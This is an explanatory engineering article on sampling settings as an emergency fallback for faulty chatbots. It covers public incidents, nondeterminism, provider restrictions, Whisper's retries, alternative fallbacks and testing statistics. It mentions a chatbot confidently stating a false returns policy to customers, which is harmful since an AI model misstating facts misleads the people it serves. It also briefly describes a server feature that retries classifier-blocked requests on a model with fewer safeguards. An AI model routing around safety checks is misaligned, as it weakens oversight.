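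Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and it normally releases changes to a small group first. Its evaluations missed what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

Benchmark scores can be too noisy to reveal a small fault. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of questions right and a fault ruins 1% of its answers at random. Its score falls by 0.8 points, but on a benchmark of 500 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.8 points. To detect the drop at two standard errors, a team would need about 20,000 questions before the change and another 20,000 after it.

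Privacy rules also limited which conversations Anthropic's engineers could read. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports looked like a random decline in quality. Lowering the temperature during the investigation would have given the engineers one more change to account for.

### ChatGPT's nonsense in February 2024

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT started giving some users garbled English. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) quotes a reply that includes the words "Would it glad your clickies to grasp-turn-tooth" and continues similarly.

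OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes the anomalous text to an optimisation that introduced a bug into the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens. Inference kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on graphics chips, produced incorrect results in certain chip configurations. The account doesn't mention temperature or top-k.

One possibility is that the kernels distorted the probabilities before sampling, giving too much to unlikely tokens. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Can someone explain to me what went wrong with ChatGPT* suggested that the effect might have been roughly equivalent to a higher temperature. If so, a lower temperature could well have reduced the nonsense.

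The other possibility is that the software drew a suitable token and then passed on the wrong number for it. OpenAI's phrase "slightly wrong numbers" fits this reading too. A token's number is only its position in a list, so the next number may stand for an unrelated word. No sampling setting could correct that error, because it would come after the draw.

The garbled reply still has the shape of a polite English question, which fits distorted probabilities better than wrong numbers. A user quoted in Gizmodo's *ChatGPT gone berserk giving nonsensical responses* noticed that replies began normally and then became incoherent, which would happen if each odd token made another more likely. This is probably the public incident that the fallback had the best chance of easing. It might not have been worth the trouble, though, because OpenAI posted that it had identified the problem only seven minutes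 after it announced its investigation.

### Stray characters and word salad since 2025

DeepSeek dealt with a similar symptom by releasing a new version of its model. In *Deepseek3.1 bugs*, a report on the Cursor code editor's forum, a user complained that DeepSeek-V3.1 often put the Chinese character 极 into file paths, which broke them. In September 2025 DeepSeek released V3.1-Terminus and advertised "no more random chars", though in the model card it claimed only to be "reducing" abnormal characters. The user reported that the new version fixed the bug.

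The repair used new weights, which suggests that the old model had learned to produce 极. If so, the character may have been fairly probable at those points. Greedy decoding would have removed it only where some other token ranked first. An engineer could have checked this by looking at the token probabilities, without changing any settings.

In 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai) described faults in serving its GLM-5 models to coding agents. According to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a summary of the company's technical post, users saw garbled text, repetition and rare characters, but engineers couldn't reproduce these on an ordinary test server. They could do so only after simulating heavy load.

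The cause was a fault in how the software handled the KV cache, the memory where a server keeps its intermediate results for the text so far. Under load, the software sometimes reused part of this memory for a new request before writes for the old one had finished. In other cases it read data that hadn't fully loaded. Both errors gave the model a damaged record of the conversation, so even its most probable token might have had little to do with the user's request. A lower temperature would have made the model pick such tokens more often. It could also have made replies that were already repeating themselves more likely to continue doing so.

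Zhipu added stricter timing rules for the cache and a monitor that stops suspicious replies. The monitor uses speculative decoding, in which a quick method drafts several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. An unusually low acceptance rate suggested garbled text, and an unusually high one suggested repetition. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* describes another safeguard for the same kind of cache. The server tags each page of the cache, changes the tag when it reassigns the page, and aborts a request if the tags don't match. In Cloudflare's tests, this reduced throughput by less than 1%.

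The public knows much less about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In August 2026, it answered some users with strings of unrelated words. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) describes a user who asked for a PDF and received several paragraphs starting "match it without and your they and two for planets". *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* (McKay, 2026) reports that another user found Grok's source links led to research sites about reinforcement learning.

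According to Сизов (2026), in *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці*, a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report, the only explanation for Grok's nonsensical text was a post from the Grok account on X calling it a "rare temporary generation glitch", and xAI didn't answer a request for comment. The words look like the output of a very high temperature, but a damaged cache or a faulty kernel could produce similar text. Starting again often cleared the problem, though not for everyone. That is some evidence against a single wrong temperature for all users, and suggests that the fault affected only some servers or requests.

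Stray Chinese text in ChatGPT is just as hard to classify. *Chinese Characters in ChatGPT* (Pinheiro, 2026) collects reports of gambling-related Chinese phrases in conversations and programming tools, and notes research that found suspicious concentrations of spam phrases in the vocabularies of language models. Pinheiro doesn't claim a common cause. If a whole phrase is one token, a single unlucky draw is enough to print it, and a top-k limit would usually prevent that. The limit might not help if the prompt or training made the phrase likely.

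At least one user saw meaningless text with the temperature already at 0. In the forum post *Gemini Flash(thinking)/Pro end with meaningless character when temperature is 0*, Long_Peng reported that one Gemini model ended a reply of more than 61,000 tokens with whitespace, and that another ended its answer with stray capital letters. Someone replied in the thread that the cause was the deterministic choice of the top token. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also produced meaningless characters when Long_Peng had it check the output at a temperature of 1, so temperature can't be the whole explanation.

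### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical output

In the refusal tests described earlier, replies to the same prompt varied even at a temperature of 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why this happens. The company gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different replies. The most common one appeared only 78 times.

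All 1,000 replies were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Once two replies differ by a token, the model continues each from different text, so they can differ further.

The differences start with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. In Python, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. In a language model the discrepancies are normally tiny, but they can change which of two nearly equal logits is higher.

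Thinking Machines found that a model can give different replies to the same prompt at temperature zero mainly because the server's load varies. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size changes with demand. Common kernels add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, which can change the result. A customer's reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Many engineers instead blame graphics chips for finishing parallel calculations in an unpredictable order, but the calculations that a model uses to generate text give the same result each time if the server processes exactly the same set of requests.

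Thinking Machines wrote kernels that do arithmetic in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies then matched. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the fastest version of these kernels took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

Rounding can matter more in long chains of reasoning. A Hacker News commenter quotes a paper's finding that the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B can vary by up to 9% under greedy decoding with 16-bit numbers.

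An engineer looking for a fault in safe mode therefore can't take two different replies at a temperature of 0 as proof that something is broken. Replaying a bad request alone on a quiet server may also hide a real fault, because it changes the batch size. Anthropic's top-k bug appeared only at certain batch sizes, and turning on debugging tools could change its behaviour. Zhipu's engineers had to recreate the load to reproduce their fault.

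Kernels whose results do not depend on batch size would give the engineer a much clearer test, since any difference between two runs would then indicate a fault. But customers were not using these kernels, so the test could pass because it had bypassed the faulty one.

When a fault is rare, a short test can wrongly suggest that the fallback has worked. Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of requests, the initial rate of Anthropic's routing error, and occurs independently in each one. An engineer who lowers the temperature and tries 20 prompts has an 85% chance of seeing no errors even if the change did nothing. The engineer would need to try about 370 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error if the fault were still there.

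### Faults that the settings could contain

The fallback is much more likely to work when a fault adds a little probability to many unlikely tokens but still ranks the good ones highest. Setting the temperature too high by mistake has this effect. None of the companies above reported such a mistake, but it is easy to make in a configuration file.

Suppose one good token has a probability of 99% and a thousand odd tokens share the remaining 1%. The table compares a healthy model with models that have one of three faults. The first fault doubles the temperature to 2, the second adds 3 to the logit of every odd token, and the third adds 12 to the logit of just one odd token. The top-k column leaves the temperature unchanged, so it is still 2 under the first fault.

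| Chance of an odd token at one step | No change | Temperature set to 0.5 | Top-k, k = 3 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy model | 1% | 0.00001% | 0.002% | 0% |
| Temperature of 2 by mistake | 76% | 0.00001% | 0.6% | 0% |
| All odd tokens raised by 3 | 17% | 0.004% | 0.04% | 0% |
| One odd token raised by 12 | 62% | 73% | 62% | 100% |

At a temperature of 2, about three in four tokens are odd, and the reply is incoherent. Lowering the temperature fixes this. A top-k limit also helps, but $k$ has to be small. With $k = 40$, each token still has about an 11% chance of being odd, which is enough to spoil almost any reply.

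The third row covers the case of a tail that has become too heavy, perhaps through a small numerical error across the whole vocabulary. Over 500 such steps, the chance of seeing at least one odd token is about 2% with a temperature of 0.5, about 18% with top-k at $k = 3$, and about 0.004% with both. The fallback might also compensate for a deployment that accidentally removed the usual top-p limit and so allowed tail tokens to be sampled again.

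These settings can help only if the code that applies them works. If a bug makes the server ignore the requested temperature, lowering it does nothing, and if a bug doubles every value, a request for 0.5 produces 1.0. An engineer can check whether the server ignores the setting by choosing a prompt that normally gets varied answers and sending it several times at a temperature of 0. The replies should be nearly identical. If they vary as much as before, the setting may not be reaching the sampler.

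## Can deployers still use these settings, and what other fallbacks exist?

Deployers often can't use these settings. By December 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had removed or restricted temperature on most of their newest models. The settings remain available mainly on models with public weights, which deployers can run themselves or rent from a hosting company. Other deployers need a different safe mode, and several of the alternatives work better than a lower temperature when a model is stating a false returns policy.

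### What each provider accepts

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k. Some values return a 400 error, which means the server rejects the request. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 also restrict these settings, so moving back to one of those models doesn't solve the problem.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove temperature and top-p unless reasoning effort is set to "none". Reasoning effort controls how much a model reasons before it replies. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have the "none" level. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, but an operator whose chatbot normally reasons would have to turn reasoning off to set the temperature. Terra reasons at medium effort by default, so turning reasoning off could easily change its answers more than the new temperature would. OpenAI's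 API has no top-k setting.

When reasoning is on, developers must also remove the options that return token probabilities, so an operator can't use those probabilities to look for uncertain answers either.

Google (2026) deprecated all three settings on 21 July 2026, when it released Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The API ignores the settings on these two models, and Google warns that future generations will return a 400 error instead. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* also lists them as ignored on that model, and in *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash*, Google asks developers to remove them.

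Google again asks developers to remove the settings for the Gemini 4 models, released in October and November 2026, but doesn't specify in its checklists what happens to a request that still contains them. Given the July warning, such a request is likely to return an error, which developers can check with one test request.

In its migration guide, Google Cloud lists top-k as fixed on every model after Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision and suggests adjusting top-p to compensate. But it also asks developers to remove top-p from all requests to Gemini 3 models, which conflicts with that suggestion.

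| Model | What happens to a custom temperature |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Some values return an error |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Unsupported |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Usable only with reasoning effort "none" |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash | Ignored |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon, Neon, Hydrogen | Google says to remove it; effect unspecified |
| Gemma 4 26B, on one hosting service | Works, from 0 to 2 |

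### The same script can work, do nothing or cause an outage

Suppose a company's emergency script sets the temperature to 0.2 in every request. The chatbot handles 10,000 requests an hour, and about 1% of its replies contain stray characters. On the hosted Gemma model, the script lowers the temperature. On Gemini 3.6 Flash, it has no effect, so about 100 replies an hour still contain stray characters while the company's dashboard shows that safe mode is on. On a model that rejects the setting, every request fails.

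A user of the Cursor code editor reported this outage in the forum post *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*. The user says Claude Opus 4.7 returned the error "`temperature` is deprecated for this model" instead of an answer.

Combinations of settings can also fail. *Claude newer models throw error when using `temperature` and `top_p`*, a bug report by lbesenyei for the website software Drupal, describes an error that appeared even when the user had set no sampling values, presumably because the software filled in defaults. An engineer who adds a temperature to a configuration that already contains top-p could trigger the same error during an incident.

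Adding a repetition penalty to stop a low temperature from causing loops can also cause failures. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list frequency and presence penalties as settings that cause an error on Gemini 3.6 Flash. A script that sends a low temperature and a frequency penalty together would therefore cause an outage without getting any benefit from the low temperature.

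EvoLink, a vendor, lists five changes in Gemini's API that can break existing code. It points out that only one of them, ignoring sampling settings, gives no warning, whereas an error would show up in the logs.

A provider can also disable the fallback without the operator changing anything. On 18 September 2026 Google announced that existing users of its Gemini 2.5 models would keep access until further notice. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes Google's announcements, Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Flash on 2 November and began redirecting requests for it to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on 1 December. A low temperature would have worked when a team tested it on the old model in November, but in December the same code would reach a model that ignores the setting.

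Gemini 3.5 Flash users had even less time, because Google announced on 8 October that it was routing their requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A user had reported in the forum thread *[Gemini 3.5 Flash] Was temperature and topP removal intentional?* that the older model's settings were gone from Google's web interface but still adjustable through the API.

An engineer can write code that catches a 400 error and retries without the setting. This keeps the service up, but the customer gets the original, possibly faulty behaviour, so the code should also alert someone. To guard against the silent failure, the team could list the model versions on which it has confirmed that the setting works, and have the script allow safe mode only for those versions.

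### Who still has control

Google gives a reason for the change: "The model manages its own sampling for optimal results." This is consistent with its earlier warning that a low temperature can make Gemini 3 loop. Anthropic and OpenAI present their restrictions as compatibility rules and give no similar reason alongside them.

Google's reason is sensible for ordinary use but less convincing during an incident, when the provider's own sampling may be broken. A forum user also objected that Gemini 3.5 Flash is unsuitable for long chats because they need a lower temperature and top-p, but offered no measurements.

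For more predictable output, Google suggests a system instruction with explicit rules. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, it also suggests changing the thinking level or supplying a response schema, which fixes the format of the output. A schema can force the chatbot to give the returns period as a whole number of days, but it can't change the answer to 14 if the model is more likely to output 30.

Providers still run the samplers, so they can presumably lower the temperature for everyone. Anthropic, for example, was already applying its own top-p limits on its servers during the 2025 faults. A customer who suspects a sampling fault can report it and wait, or move to another model.

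Operators have more choice when a model's weights are public. EmpirioLabs' *gemma 4 26b a4b*, a hosting company's page for one of Google's open models, lists a temperature range of 0 to 2 with a default of 1.0, and a default top-p of 0.95. A company that runs its own server can add top-k or refusal-gated decoding, but it also becomes responsible for finding kernel and cache faults.

### Whisper retries at a higher temperature

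OpenAI's Whisper, an open speech recogniser released in 2022, has an automatic fallback that changes the temperature in the opposite direction. Whisper transcribes a recording in windows of up to 30 seconds. It starts each window at a temperature of 0, then runs two checks on the text:

- **Repetition.** The software divides the size of the text in bytes by its size after compression. Repeated phrases compress very well, so a ratio above 2.4 fails the check.
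- **Probability.** The software averages the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities. An average below −1 fails, which corresponds to a typical token probability of $e^{-1}$, or about 37%.

If the text fails either check, Whisper transcribes the same audio again at a temperature of 0.2, then at 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and stops at the first attempt that passes both. If none passes, it keeps the last one. But if the model gives a probability above 60% that nobody is speaking and the text also fails the probability check, Whisper stops retrying and skips the window.

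Suppose a caller pauses while background music plays, and Whisper gets stuck on "Thank you for calling." With invented but plausible numbers, the retries might go like this:

| Temperature | Text size | Compressed size | Ratio | Average log-probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 bytes | 50 bytes | 12 | −0.1 | Too repetitive, retry |
| 0.2 | 540 bytes | 180 bytes | 3.0 | −0.3 | Too repetitive, retry |
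| 0.4 | 420 bytes | 250 bytes | 1.7 | −0.6 | Accept |

If the first attempt loops, it easily passes the probability check because looping text has a very high probability. Only the compression ratio check detects the loop. Whisper calculates the probabilities before it applies the temperature to the logits, so a retry that draws many unlikely tokens tends to fail the probability check. This somewhat limits how much nonsense the extra randomness can let through.

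Whisper also limits how far a bad window can affect later ones. Normally it gives the model the preceding text as context, but after accepting a window at a temperature above 0.5, it leaves that text out for the next window.

Raising the temperature makes sense for Whisper because it starts with greedy decoding, which is prone to loops, and because the recording limits what a reasonable transcript can contain. A chatbot that produces odd words at a temperature of 1.0 has a different problem, which more randomness would make worse.

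An operator who controls the sampler could still use the method by generating a reply at a low temperature, measuring its compression ratio, and retrying at a higher temperature if it is looping. The customer may have to wait through several attempts, and a chatbot that displays its reply as it writes will already have shown the loop. Neither check would catch a fluent falsehood such as "Returns are free, permanently", which can be both probable and unrepetitive.

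### Other fallbacks and the faults they address

A good fallback removes the part of the system causing harm, or at least stops customers from relying on it. So the right choice depends on what the engineer knows about the fault.

| Suspected fault | Fallback | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A recent change to a prompt, document or program | Roll back the change | The operator changed nothing, or the old version no longer exists |
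| A fault in one provider's model or servers | Use another model | The prompt or documents are wrong, so the new model repeats the error |
| Harmful actions through software tools | Disable the tools | The harm is in what the chatbot writes |
| False statements about a correctly documented policy | Show the source document without generated text | The search finds the wrong document |
| Unreliable answers on one topic | Abstain and refer the customer elsewhere | The topic filter misses some questions |
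| Rare but expensive mistakes | Have a person approve each reply | There are too many replies to check |
| Serious harm with an unknown cause | Shut the chatbot down | Customers have no other way to get urgent help |

In the opening case, nobody had deployed new software before the chatbot began promising free returns. The operator may be able to restore an old prompt or document, but may not be able to get the previous model back if the provider changed it. For example, developers can no longer run Gemini 2.5 Flash, even if they request it by name.

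Switching to another model can fail even if that model gives good answers. Claude Fable 5.2 requires Anthropic to retain data for 30 days. If a company using Claude Opus 5 under an older zero-retention agreement switched to Fable, every request would return an error unless the company had changed that arrangement or obtained Anthropic's express permission. Fable also has lower token limits than Opus 5 at each service tier, so it may not handle all of a busy chatbot's traffic. An operator should check the retention terms and token limits long before an incident.

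Disabling tools can cause a similar problem. When a conversation with Fable 5.2 continues, the developer's code normally sends back the model's earlier reasoning. If the code has since changed the system prompt or tool list, the reasoning no longer matches what came before it, and by default the request returns a 400 error. Adding an emergency instruction such as "do not discuss returns" to the system prompt could therefore break every conversation already in progress if the company's own code manages the history.

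Anthropic still supports a setting that lets operators tell the model not to call tools on a given turn, without changing the tool list. Developers can also add a system message mid-conversation on platforms that support it. Releasebot lists a comparable Google option, released in public preview on 3 December 2026, that lets developers add instructions or remove tools during a conversation with Gemini 4 Carbon, Neon or Hydrogen.

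For the false returns policy, showing the source document is probably the best temporary measure. The chatbot's search function finds the company's returns page and displays the relevant passage or a link. The model writes nothing, so it can't misquote a 14-day limit as 30 days. But if the page is out of date, customers will see the wrong policy until someone corrects the page.

A company could also write a fixed set of approved replies and use a model only to match each question to one of them. A model like Gemini Decision 1, which Google released in November 2026, could do this because it sorts inputs into categories and generates no text. The model might pick the wrong reply, but it couldn't invent a new policy.

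To make a chatbot abstain, a deployer needs only a filter for the affected topic. If 10,000 customers ask about returns and the filter recognises 95% of those questions, 500 still reach the faulty chatbot. With greedy decoding, all 10,000 customers get the false promise if free returns are the model's top answer. Even a mediocre filter would leave far fewer customers with the false promise, and the chatbot can keep answering questions about deliveries and opening hours.

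Human review of 10,000 replies, at a minute each, takes about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. If only 5% of the replies mention money, one person can check those in a little over eight hours. Reviewers also need a copy of the real policy.

Shutdown is still the right choice when the harm is severe and the engineer can't tell which requests are affected. It's also the easiest fallback to test, since the operator only has to confirm that the chatbot stops and that customers see a way to reach a person.

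### Anthropic's retry on another model

Anthropic already runs an automatic fallback between models, though for a different purpose. Claude Fable 5.2 has safety classifiers, programs that can decline a request and label it with a risk category. If the developer has turned on the fallback, Anthropic's server retries the declined request on another Claude model.

Developers can let Anthropic choose the second model for each category or supply their own list. Fable 5.2 can fall back only to Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. Requests in the category for attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning are never retried on the server, and the developer receives the refusal. As of December 2026 the feature is in beta on Anthropic's own API and on one version of its Google Cloud service.

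The second model receives the conversation's text and tool calls but not Fable's earlier reasoning. The request still succeeds, but the first turn after the switch can be slower and more expensive. Operators should test how the loss of that reasoning affects long tasks.

This design has a clear trigger and a short list of permitted targets, which an emergency temperature change usually lacks. But it is meant to get an answer for a customer whose request a classifier has blocked. Fable's classifiers cover more categories than Opus 5's, so Opus 5 may answer some requests that Fable's classifiers blocked. A chatbot that confidently promises free returns never triggers the retry, because it hasn't refused anything.

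### How to test a low-temperature fallback

An operator who still has access to these settings should test them before an incident, on the exact model that customers use. Christian_Twemlow reports in *Gemini 2.5 TTS Model Not Working at Low Temperatures* that one of Google's speech models returned a timeout error or silent audio at low temperatures.

A reasonable procedure has seven steps:

1. Save a sample of real conversations and remove personal data. Include ordinary requests, known failures, hard questions and conversations in which the chatbot has already said something false.
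2. Confirm that the setting reaches the model.
3. Replay every conversation at the normal and fallback settings.
4. Compare the two replies to each input. Count false statements, refusals, loops and unfinished answers, and record the length. Don't tell the people judging the replies which setting produced which one.
5. Run a load test.
6. Try the fallback on a small share of live traffic.
7. Write down when to turn it on, when to turn it off and who decides.

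For step 2, a temperature of 0 gives a clearer signal than a moderate one. If a prompt gets one answer 60% of the time and another 40% under plain sampling, a temperature of 0.5 changes the split to about 69% to 31%, and the engineer would need roughly 400 replies at each setting to detect that change reliably. At a temperature of 0, ten replies should all agree, which would happen only about 0.6% of the time under plain sampling. Ten matching replies therefore confirm that the API uses the value it receives. The team should also log the model version that the provider returns with each reply, in case the provider has rerouted the requests.

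Replaying saved traffic won't reproduce a fault that exists only on a busy server. A company that runs its own model can imitate such a fault by adding a fixed amount to the logits of a few unwanted tokens. By varying that amount, it can find the point where the fallback stops helping and starts making those tokens more common.

Pairing the replies in step 4 makes a small test much more informative. Suppose a team replays 500 questions:

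| | Fallback correct | Fallback wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Normal setting correct | 430 | 8 |
| Normal setting wrong | 22 | 40 |

The fallback scores 90.4% and the normal setting 87.6% on the same questions. They disagree on only 30 questions, and the fallback is right on 22 of them. If neither setting were better, a split at least that uneven would happen about 1.6% of the time. If the team instead treated the scores as results from two separate sets of questions, the chance of a difference this large would be about 16%. The team should still read the eight answers that only the fallback gets wrong, since one of them might be a false promise about refunds.

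The load test matters because looping replies are so long. If a normal reply has 300 tokens and a looping one runs to 32,000, a loop rate of 1% raises the average to 617 tokens. The fallback would then roughly double the number of tokens the server generates, when the service may already be under strain.

For model upgrades, Google recommends the same order, with tests on saved data first, then a load test, then live traffic if the application needs it. It describes canary releases, in which a small group of users gets the new version first, and parallel runs of the old and new versions. If live results differ greatly from the earlier ones, Google advises building a new offline test that covers the gap. The same applies to a fallback. Customers who stay on the normal settings also provide a comparison. Without it, a fault that faded on its own could be mistaken for one that the lower temperature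 fixed.

Operators can decide whether to turn the fallback on by repeating the failing prompt at the normal setting, as in the earlier check. If an odd word appears in one or two of ten replies, at different points, a lower temperature is worth trying. If the same false promise appears in eight of ten, the operator should use a topic filter or the source document instead.

Turning the fallback off is harder to get right, because it can reduce bad replies even if nobody has fixed the cause. The team can keep generating some replies at the normal settings without showing them to customers, and return to those settings only when the hidden replies are free of the problem. A time limit, perhaps four hours, would force someone to decide whether to continue. The script should also turn the fallback off automatically if API errors or unfinished replies rise above a preset level.

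Finally, the team has to decide how many clean replies are enough. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, so a chatbot with 10,000 customers a day could pass this test and still fail nearly 100 of them daily. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials, and ruling out 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound to about 1.6%.

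The trials also have to resemble the traffic the chatbot will get and be independent of each other. Ten replies to each of 30 questions provide less evidence than one reply to each of 300 questions. Under greedy decoding, asking one question 300 times provides little more evidence than asking it once.
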